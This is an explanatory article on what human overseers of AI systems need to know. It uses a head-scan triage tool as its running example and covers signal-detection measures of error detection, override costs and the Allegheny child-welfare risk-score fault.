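# Epistemic Access in Human Oversight of AI: What Overseers Must Know About a System and About the Effects of Intervening

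## What epistemic access means

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and step in when it threatens to cause harm. It is a common safeguard in medicine, hiring and transport, and European Union law requires it for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Overseers can reduce harm only if they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that lowers it. Researchers call this knowledge epistemic access.

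A radiologist in an emergency department might read head scans with the help of an AI tool. The tool searches each CT scan for bleeding inside the skull, highlights suspect regions, attaches a probability score and moves worrying scans up the queue. It sometimes highlights a harmless calcium deposit or misses a real bleed. The radiologist has full authority to ignore the tool, but that authority helps the patient only if the radiologist can tell that the tool is wrong about this particular scan while other patients are waiting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses head scans as one of four worked examples for a general framework of oversight. The others are hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery.

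### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. A colleague who happens to notice a fault is not overseeing the system, because oversight is deliberate. Somebody has to give the overseer the role, train them for it and make room for it in the organisation. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually observing the system's behaviour and outputs and comparing them with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. When the overseer finds a risk through monitoring, they intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior or having the system retrained. When the radiologist rejects a single highlighted region, that intervention is an override.

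The two activities form a loop, because an intervention changes the situation and the overseer then has to look again. Different people also carry them out over different timescales. The radiologist corrects one report tonight, while a clinical safety officer reviews weeks of results and may find that the tool has become less accurate, which nobody could see from a single scan. The officer knows nothing about tonight's patient, so one person rarely has all the knowledge a hospital needs to oversee the tool.

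Overseers also differ in their role in the decision. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 research seminar where the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished a human "in the loop", who approves the system's output, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the process and can intervene. The radiologist is in the loop if the tool drafts a report that has no effect until the radiologist signs it, and on the loop if the tool reorders the queue by itself and the radiologist can pull a scan forward. Unlike someone in the loop, a person on the loop is not prompted to look at every case and has to work out when to look, which takes some additional knowledge of where the tool tends to fail.

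### The four conditions of effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reason that if people oversee AI systems to reduce risk, then oversight is effective when the overseer is in a position to reduce risk reliably. They argue that this holds if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or reports that the workplace ignores by default.

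One definition of epistemic access is that the overseer "has sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The overseer must know that a risk is imminent and which action could reduce it.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep or a seizure removes it. A badly designed job can also remove it. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off, the oversight fails even though the overseer is healthy and willing.

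An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person may understand the system perfectly and have full control over it, but still lacks fitting intentions.

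Sterz and colleagues deliberately did not list competence as a separate condition, because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which makes the other conditions easier to meet. They also concede that someone who wanted oversight to serve a different end, such as accuracy or accountability, might define effectiveness differently. The participants in the 2025 seminar adopted the four conditions, and Gaube and colleagues built their framework partly on them. Because some of the same researchers worked on all three documents, the agreement among the documents is only modest evidence that the wider field has settled on this account.

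### What an overseer may need to understand

Sterz and colleagues break epistemic access down into the things an overseer typically needs to understand. The head scan example shows how different these things are.

The overseer needs to understand what the system is doing. For example, a tool that checks brain scans only for bleeding will flag nothing when a patient has a tumour but no bleeding. A radiologist who takes that result to mean the brain is healthy has misunderstood the tool, even if it worked perfectly.

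Overseers need to know what state the system is in. One possible technical failure that Gaube and colleagues list is that the images never reach the server running the AI. A scan that the tool never received might look the same on the radiologist's screen as one it has cleared. The patient may also have moved in the scanner, leaving the images below the quality the tool needs.

Overseers need to understand the possible risks and benefits. A missed bleed can delay surgery, a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment, and a long run of false alarms makes people pay less attention to the next one. The benefit is that urgent scans get read sooner. For their knowledge of the risks to be usable, overseers must also know where those risks are concentrated. Gaube and colleagues mention calcium deposits, changes left by earlier surgery, and scanners or patient groups that differ from those the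 tool was trained on.

Overseers need to know which means of influence exist. The radiologist can ignore the highlighted region, rewrite the report, alert the stroke team, or report the fault to the people who can restrict or suspend the tool. A radiologist who doesn't know about the last option can still help tonight's patient but won't report the fault, which could then affect later patients.

Overseers need to know what effects an intervention will have. Overriding one output corrects one report but doesn't change the tool, so a similar deposit in another patient will probably trigger another false alarm. Suspending the tool ends its false alarms but also stops it from moving real bleeds to the front of the queue.

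Overseers also need to judge which of these effects is best. Technical information cannot settle whether the department should accept longer waits for everyone to spare some patients a misleading result. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer may need knowledge of norms, social circumstances or culture, without which they could not assess certain risks.

Half of these items mostly concern what happens after the overseer has spotted an error. When the overseer acts on the system itself or on a process that is still running, a well-meant intervention can do harm that the overseer did not foresee. This is less of a concern with a single head scan, where usually the hard part is finding the mistake and the correction is obvious.

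Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, which they liken to detecting a signal against background noise. In their account, an overseer gains such knowledge during a shift only if a cue is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A probability score that sits in a log file, for example, is unavailable to a radiologist, and one in a crowded corner of the screen is easy to overlook. Even a radiologist who reads the score carefully can draw the wrong conclusion if the tool reports high confidence on cases it often gets wrong.

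### Sufficient knowledge, and how much that is

Sterz and colleagues define oversight by its purpose, so they allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. The radiologist can see that the highlighted region is a calcium deposit without knowing how a neural network arrives at a score of 0.83. In another of their examples, an overseer sees that a factory robot is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. The overseer may have no idea why the robot is moving as it is, but to prevent the injury they only need to know that the worker is about to get hurt and that the button stops the machine.

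An obvious objection is that "sufficient" is vague. A hospital manager could not tell from the definition whether the night-shift radiologists have epistemic access, and two managers could apply it to the same radiologist and disagree. Sterz and colleagues reply that they left the term open deliberately, because different settings require different amounts of knowledge and a fixed level would be wrong in most of them. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and calling an overseer effective means that they are effective enough for their setting. Sterz and colleagues say that how much is enough is beyond the scope of their paper. They list its high level of abstraction and the need for experts in each field to fill in the detail among its limitations.

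The reply works as a defence of the definition, since "safe" and "healthy" also depend on context and people use both words without much trouble. But it gives the manager little help. Someone still has to measure how often radiologists catch the tool's errors, and someone has to decide how many missed bleeds are tolerable, which measurement cannot settle. Langer and colleagues report that the seminar's working group on law reached a similar view, that any threshold of sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement.

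### Knowledge and moral responsibility

Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection between the person and the event, enough knowledge of the situation, and some autonomy. Sterz and colleagues base their conditions of causal power, epistemic access and self-control on these requirements. An overseer who meets all three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. They summarize this as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

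The link has a practical consequence. A hospital cannot make the radiologist morally responsible for the tool's errors just by writing "overseer" into the job description. If the hospital or the vendor keeps back what it knows about the tool's weaknesses, the radiologist may lack epistemic access, and then, on this account, does not bear responsibility for a risk that they could not have recognised. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements of this kind, in which an organisation shifts the blame for a failure onto an individual overseer who had little chance of preventing it. (Sterz and colleagues caution that their concept is a moral one, and that legal definitions of responsibility vary a good deal.)

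Suppose, though, that the hospital offered thorough training and the radiologist skipped it. Tonight the radiologist does not know that the tool confuses calcium with blood, so the knowledge condition fails. A strict reading would then excuse the radiologist, which hardly anyone would accept.

Philosophers deal with such cases by tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend tracing from one person to a whole chain of people and machines. They were responding to the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it was. They did not think having a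 person in the loop was enough, since someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has a causal role but almost no information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a later discussion of their framework, adds that human involvement guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human ability.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to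 account for those effects.

The first half of the tracing condition resembles epistemic access, but it is weaker in one respect, because any suitable person in the chain can satisfy it. An engineer at the vendor who knows where the bleeding detector fails, and who accepts responsibility for it, could satisfy the tracing condition while the radiologist on duty knows none of this. The engineer's knowledge helps the patient only if it has reached the radiologist. Epistemic access, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, must belong to the overseer and concern the current situation, including the system's state and the available options.

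The tracing condition is stricter in another respect, because the same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept that its use is their business but overestimate the weapon. The two groups together have all the necessary understanding, but nobody is in control because no one person has both kinds. The same split could arise between a software vendor and a radiology department.

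Their account also covers the radiologist who skipped the training. Pilots who fly with automatic collision avoidance have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot could have checked but did not, and then finds himself locked into a bad situation, he is responsible because of that earlier failure. Designers also have a duty to build systems that let users make this check without undue difficulty.

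Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their tracking condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the belief would have been different had the facts been different. They illustrate it with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost without fail, but did so by responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The paper applies the test to systems and to the beliefs people form by using them, but it fits an overseer's approvals equally well. A radiologist who accepts every output of a tool that is right 98 times in 100 will also be right 98 times in 100. But because they accept the two wrong outputs too, their approval gives no information about which outputs are wrong. The patient needs an overseer who can provide that information.

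### Older roots in the study of automation

Psychologists raised these concerns decades before hospitals used neural networks. The best-known statement is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement destroys the knowledge the operator needs to do that job.

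Part of that knowledge is a long-term understanding of how the process behaves. People build it up by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they lose it when they stop. Early automated plants worked well partly because the people monitoring them had once run the process by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skill. Another part is an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have time to do this, and so acts on minimal information.

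An operator who only monitors an automated system can still fail to catch problems. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to contain. Bainbridge's most relevant argument for AI is that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator then has no standard by which to judge those decisions, cannot check them in real time, and can at most ask whether they seem acceptable.

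"Impossible" is too strong as a general verdict. A radiologist can often recognise a calcium deposit that the tool has misidentified, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people caught the errors of automated systems. *The ironies of human factors (2025)*, a reply to Bainbridge's tradition, objects to treating human variability as a defect to control, arguing that few of the usual safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. But Bainbridge's question gets harder as systems improve, because there are fewer cases in which the overseer plainly knows better.

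The other main source is the study of situation awareness, which began with pilots and soldiers. Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. A radiologist who sees a bright patch on the scan is at the first level, one who recognises it as fresh blood pressing on the brain is at the second, and one who expects the patient to deteriorate within the hour is at the third. A novice may perceive everything an expert perceives and still not understand what it means. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness.

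Endsley's levels overlap considerably with the list by Sterz and colleagues, with projection corresponding roughly to knowing what effects an intervention will have. With AI, the overseer needs this awareness of both the patient and the tool. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes awareness of an AI system's current and projected performance as critical for overseeing it. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley found Bainbridge's warnings still pertinent and identified new difficulties, including that AI systems are hard to understand and their limitations hard to see.

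### Not knowing, not attending and not being able to act

Overseers sometimes fail to use relevant knowledge that is available to them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It leads to what *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls errors of omission and commission. The radiologist makes an error of omission by missing a bleed because the tool raised no alert. The radiologist makes an error of commission by correctly judging a patch harmless, then changing the diagnosis because the tool called it blood.

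Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to direct one's attention elsewhere. The habit sets in when nothing bad happens for a while. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the bias to laziness. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that a related problem, complacency, arises when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A radiologist with a ringing phone and a full queue works under these conditions.

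A missed bleed can therefore have different explanations. Perhaps the radiologist did not know that the tool performs badly on patients with earlier brain surgery. Perhaps they knew this but glanced at the blank result and moved on. Or perhaps they saw the bleed and reported it, and the department acted on the tool's result anyway. Better information about the tool would help in the first case. In the second, the radiologist needs a lighter workload, or a routine in which they record a judgement before seeing the tool's. In the third, further training would be wasted, and the hospital has to give the radiologist real authority over the outcome.

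A lack of epistemic access can be hard to distinguish from other failures of oversight. Sterz and colleagues count automation bias among the things that undermine epistemic access, since people who stop checking a system soon no longer know what it is doing, but they also say that one could interpret the resulting carelessness as a failure of self-control or of intentions. Severe time pressure can take away both knowledge and the power to act. The hospital's records may not help much, because a log entry showing that a wrong result went unchallenged is compatible with all of these explanations. To choose between them, an investigator would have to find out what the radiologist had learned about the tool, what they looked at that night, and what would have happened if they had objected.

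## Measuring whether an overseer can detect errors

A radiologist who accepts every output is right exactly as often as the tool, so a hospital cannot tell from a count of correct verdicts whether its overseers find the tool's mistakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose instead using a measure from signal detection theory, which studies decisions made on noisy evidence. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

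### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Objecting to a correct output is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct acceptance. (Psychologists usually call this last case a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that there is anything to detect.) Two rates summarize these four counts. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for correct outputs.

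The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some impression that it might be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions in each group follow a normal curve and both curves have the same width. Then:

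d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and at zero the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. The response criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. An overseer with a positive c wants a lot of evidence before objecting, and one with a negative c objects readily. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which is a different thing.)

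*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) uses a memory test to show why the two numbers need separating. One person recognises 84 percent of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16 percent of the new ones. Another recognises 98 percent of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well. Their accuracy averaged over old and new faces still differs, at 84 and 74 percent, because the second person says "I've seen this one" more readily, with a c of about −1.

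Wixted adds that a test must include items of both kinds, and that researchers forget this surprisingly often. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on scans the tool got wrong would learn their hit rate (H) but not their false-alarm rate (F), so it could not distinguish a radiologist who is good at detecting errors from one who objects to everything.

### What changes each number

Langer, Baum and Schlicker divide the influences on error detection into features of the task, the system and the person, any of which may affect sensitivity, response bias or both. With head scans, a sharper image or long experience with calcium deposits would probably raise d′, since both make wrong outputs easier to tell from correct ones. Wixted lists instructions, incentives and the trade-off between speed and accuracy as influences on the criterion. A department that reprimands radiologists for delays,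 for example, gives them a reason to accept more outputs, and it can do this without changing their sensitivity.

Display design can also shift the criterion. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), people in London judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a face recognition system. Some participants saw the system's similarity score and others saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards answering "match".

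An experiment with AI models as overseers shows that a single accuracy score can mislead. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see a customer review that exposed the fault. When the researchers added increasingly detailed accounts of the checks that the recommending system had supposedly carried out, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. But the auditing models still caught practically every bad recommendation, and d′, which measures how well they distinguished bad recommendations from good ones, stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Accuracy fell because the models became more inclined to reject recommendations, wrongly rejecting 60 percent of the good ones instead of 39 percent.

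Chen and colleagues conclude that poor sensitivity calls for a more capable overseer, while a misplaced criterion calls for recalibration. Their own data complicate this a little. Those figures come from a condition in which the reviews did not indicate which restaurant they described, and in about 60 percent of the false alarms the stated reason was that the model could not tell. Labelling the reviews eliminated that reason and cut the false alarms considerably. So a shift in the criterion can itself be a symptom of missing information, and telling the overseer to be less suspicious would have been the wrong remedy for much of it. (The exact values of d′ also deserve some caution, because the formula becomes unstable when the hit rate is close to 100 percent. No human overseers took part.)

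### Unfair outputs

To compute H and F, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. For a head scan, a later scan or an operation often shows whether there was a bleed. Unfair outputs are harder to identify because one first has to choose a standard of fairness, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) add in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that the available definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

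Suppose a hiring tool screens 200 men and 200 women, of whom 100 men and 50 women meet the job's requirements, and shortlists exactly those 150 people. The tool is fair by one common standard, because it treats all qualified applicants alike, but unfair by another, because it shortlists half of the men and only a quarter of the women. An overseer who objects to the shortlist scores a false alarm under the first standard and a hit under the second. Data about the overseer can't show which standard is right, so the employer or the law has to set one before anyone can compute d′.

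An overseer may find nothing wrong in any single application, because unfairness to a group appears only as a pattern across many of them. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the monitoring of group fairness to people who review data collected over days or weeks. A test that shows an overseer one output at a time would not measure whether the overseer can detect such patterns.

### A worked example

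The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The head scan tool drafts 1,000 reports, of which 50 are wrong. The baseline overseer catches 60 percent of the wrong reports and flags 10 percent of the correct ones. The suspicious overseer has the same sensitivity but a lower threshold for flagging reports. The better-informed overseer knows more about where the tool fails and flags no more correct reports than the baseline overseer.

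| Overseer | H | F | d′ | c | Wrong reports caught (of 50) | Correct reports flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 30 | 95 |
| Suspicious | 0.84 | 0.30 | 1.54 | −0.24 | 42 | 285 |
| Better-informed | 0.89 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.03 | 44 | 95 |

The suspicious overseer and the better-informed one catch nearly the same number of errors, but the suspicious one sends three times as many correct reports back for another look. A hospital that counted only caught errors would miss this difference and rate them as equals. Percent correct is also misleading, because an overseer who never objects, and so catches no errors, judges 950 of the 1,000 reports correctly, compared with 885 for the baseline overseer.

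(The better-informed overseer's c is lower than the baseline overseer's, but this does not mean they object more readily to correct reports. The curve for wrong reports has moved away, and the midpoint from which c is measured has moved with it. It is safer to read c together with F.)

### When an override makes things worse

So far the overseer has only raised objections. What the patient gets depends on what happens next. Suppose an override repairs a wrong report with probability q and spoils a correct one with probability r. A repair can fail because the radiologist replaces one mistake with another, and a correct report can survive a false alarm because the radiologist looks again and leaves it alone. The baseline overseer then removes, on average, this many errors:

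30q − 95r

With q = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the overseer removes 14.5 errors overall. If r rises to 0.5, the reports end up with 23.5 more errors than before the oversight, even though the overseer is just as able to detect errors. The break-even point, where oversight leaves the number of errors unchanged, is at r of about 0.25.

Extra suspicion looks worse on this accounting than in the table. At r = 0.1, the suspicious overseer catches 12 more errors than the baseline overseer but removes fewer on net, about 5. At r = 0.5, they add about 109. The better-informed overseer removes about 26 errors at r = 0.1 but still adds about 12 at r = 0.5, because the damage from their overrides outweighs the benefit of better detection.

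Many AI outputs are yes-or-no answers. For these, q and r both equal 1, because reversing an answer always corrects a wrong one and spoils a right one. If the baseline overseer reversed every answer they doubted, the accuracy of a system that was right 95 percent of the time would fall to 88.5 percent.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which physicians gave the right answer for only about 81 percent of heart recordings, although their AI tool was correct on about 90 percent. Mueller and colleagues describe earlier face-matching experiments in which people overturned many of an accurate system's correct decisions, even though they knew its exact accuracy.

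In an example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, an AI tool diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly and doctors diagnose 80 percent correctly. If the diagnosis is a yes or no, and a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the two will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The tool will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8. A doctor who overrides the tool at every disagreement brings accuracy down to 80 percent, the same as without the tool. To do better than the tool, the doctor has to know something about which disagreements the tool has wrong.

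Whether such oversight has failed depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two possible goals: that the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the human alone. In the face-matching experiments, most people did better with the system than without it, but the average human-AI pair still did far worse than the system alone. A hospital should decide which goal it has before it measures oversight.

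### How suspicious an overseer should be

There is a best place for the threshold, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's use of AI, gives the standard formula for it. The overseer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

β = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (loss from a needless objection ÷ gain from a justified one)

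The worked example has 19 correct reports for every wrong one. If the only aim is to minimise the number of errors, a needless objection loses r and a justified one gains q, so β = 19r/q. The corresponding criterion in the simple model is c = ln(β)/d′.

For the baseline overseer with q = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the best c is about 0.56. Their actual c is 0.51, so they are already doing about as well as their sensitivity allows. At r = 0.5 the best c rises to about 1.6. An overseer who followed it would catch only 10 of the 50 wrong reports, flag about 8 correct ones, and remove roughly 4 errors on balance. With exactly the same eyes, an overseer who did not know how often their overrides go wrong would keep the old threshold and add 23.5 errors. Knowledge of what an intervention does is therefore worth something even to a person whose ability to spot mistakes never changes. (The precise figures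 depend on the far tails of the normal curves, where the model is least trustworthy.)

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A missed bleed can kill someone, while a needless second look takes a few minutes, so there is good reason to accept many false alarms. The acceptable number depends heavily on how rare errors are. Chen and colleagues calculated that the extra suspicion in their experiment, where half of the recommendations were faulty, would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5 percent had been faulty, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, the factor would have been nearly 300.

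### Rare errors

When errors are rare, the measurement itself is less reliable. If a radiologist checks 100 reports and only 5 are wrong, they may well catch all 5. H is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count, giving H = (hits + 0.5)/(wrong outputs + 1). With F at 0.10, a radiologist who catches all 5 errors gets a d′ of about 2.7, and missing one lowers it to about 2.0. Even with the 50 errors in the worked example, the baseline overseer's d′ would be uncertain, between roughly 1.2 and 1.9.

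The hospital could plant more errors in the test, and Wixted recommends improving the procedure over relying on corrections, but people behave differently when errors are common. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which participants missed a quarter of the mismatched faces when mismatches made up half of the pairs, and nearly half when mismatches made up a tenth. A test with many planted errors would therefore probably overstate how well overseers detect errors in their normal work. A test with a realistic share of errors has to be long, or its results have to be pooled over many sessions.

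### Why a low score does not identify the cause

Suppose the better-informed overseer from the worked example is overworked, so they examine half of the reports properly and approve the other half unread. Their hit rate drops from 0.89 to 0.44 and their false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.05, which gives a d′ of about 1.50. The baseline overseer, who knows less but reads every report, has a d′ of 1.54. The overworked overseer's c is higher, at about 0.89, but a less knowledgeable person who wanted more evidence before objecting would produce the same d′ and c. The hospital could not tell from the scores alone whether to offer training or hire another radiologist.

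It could find out by giving the same person similar scans without the queue and asking for a verdict on each. If d′ then rose to 2.5, the person had the knowledge all along.

Gaube and colleagues offer a more detailed list of places to look. They begin with three preconditions for monitoring.

An overseer must have access to information that can reveal errors. Useful cues include outputs that break a rule of the field, valid confidence estimates, and signs that the current patients differ from those in the training data. These cues help little if they arrive too late or are spread across several computer systems.

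The overseer must detect the information. A poor interface, too little time, or a lack of motivation or training can prevent this. Alerts that put the most urgent cases first can help.

The overseer must interpret the available information correctly. Their interpretation depends on their prior beliefs, their experience, and the perceived downsides of errors and of intervening, so it involves their response criterion as well as their sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem and feedback on past outcomes. For example, a radiologist who never hears what the follow-up scan showed cannot tell which of their objections were right.

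Two further preconditions concern intervention. Oversight capability means that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation, and can coordinate with others who share the job. Intervention feasibility means that a suitable action exists and is workable at that moment, given the effort and cost involved, the urgency of the case, what the rules permit, and the harm a mistaken intervention could do.

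These last two affect q and r, and they can also distort the measurement of d′. Suppose a radiologist sees that a report is wrong but lacks permission to edit it. If the hospital counts only overrides, it will record a miss. To avoid this, testers should ask overseers whether they believe each output is wrong, and separately record what they did about it.

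## Child-welfare screeners who were shown wrong risk scores

Researchers can seldom measure how well overseers detect errors in a real workplace, because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. An exception occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault in 2016 and 2017 meant that staff at a child-abuse hotline often saw miscalculated risk scores. Researchers later worked out the correct scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether the staff had followed the wrong scores.

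### The screeners' task and the score

When someone phones the hotline, a call screener records the allegation, looks the family up in the county's databases and recommends whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the report) or close the report without an investigation ("screen it out"). A supervisor makes the final decision. Regulations require investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse or bodily injury. Staff have discretion over the rest, which include reports of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents.

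The databases hold hundreds of items about the people in a report, more than a screener can easily take in. The county therefore introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Its original version used two statistical models, one to estimate how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home and the other to estimate how likely somebody was to report the child again. The tool turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Staff could still screen out a flagged report with a supervisor's approval.

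The score predicts what official bodies will do over a period of up to two years. It does not directly measure whether a child is safe tonight, which many screeners think is their job to decide.

### The fault and the reconstruction

The tool queried the county's databases while the screener was working on the report. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the model might receive a count of zero for a parent with several earlier referrals. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores shown to screeners with scores recalculated afterwards from the county's records. A "correct" score here means a correctly calculated one, which can still be a bad forecast.

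The recalculated scores are an imperfect check because some inputs had changed as cases progressed, for instance when staff named a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. If some of that later information came from investigations, the recalculated scores might make the screeners' decisions look better than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter much less than the false zeros.

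The same researchers published a more cautious reanalysis two years later. In it, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also under the title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, counted 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months in which staff had seen a score and had a choice. The displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22 percent of them. It was too low in 53 percent and too high in 24 percent. Most of the errors were small, but they had a large effect on the flags:

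| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flag should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the reports that should have carried a flag went to the screener without one.

### How often staff followed the scores

Staff coped well with scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. Staff screened in reports that should have carried a flag at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

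The evidence about mistaken flags is much weaker. Staff screened in 66 percent of all reports that showed a flag, and 57 percent of those that showed one by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that people were more likely to overrule a mistaken flag. But the reanalysis found only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 42 and 72 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. Even if real, the difference is small. If overruling a flag counts as an objection, the hit rate is 0.43 and the false-alarm rate about 0.34, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. This is a rough use of the measure, since there can be good reasons to overrule a correctly calculated flag. Fogliato and colleagues even saw a hint of automation bias in these 41 reports. The mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations were less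 likely to lead to services for the family. Neither result was statistically significant at the level they had set.

The good results could also have come from screeners ignoring the score. Decisions based only on the files would also have matched the recalculated scores better than the displayed ones. To show that screeners resisted wrong scores, the researchers therefore had to show that screeners used the scores at all.

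They did find that after the tool arrived in August 2016, staff screened in 71 percent of the reports that would have deserved a flag, up from 58 percent, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 percent. The reanalysis, which used a somewhat different sample, found a rise from 65 to 77 percent. The flag cannot explain the whole increase, because most of these reports never displayed one. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most still displayed a fairly high score, and suggest that the tool may also have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool worked partly by changing how people read the files, which would have helped them even when the displayed score was wrong.

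### Why they could catch errors without knowing of the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the screeners had other information. They had heard the caller, and they could open the records that the tool was misreading. When the tool wrongly counted no earlier referrals, screeners could still find them in the database. Many screeners had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the raw records.

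This independent information gave them epistemic access to the case, even though they did not know the tool was broken. A screener who has read a long file on a family can find a score of 6 implausible without knowing about a faulty query.

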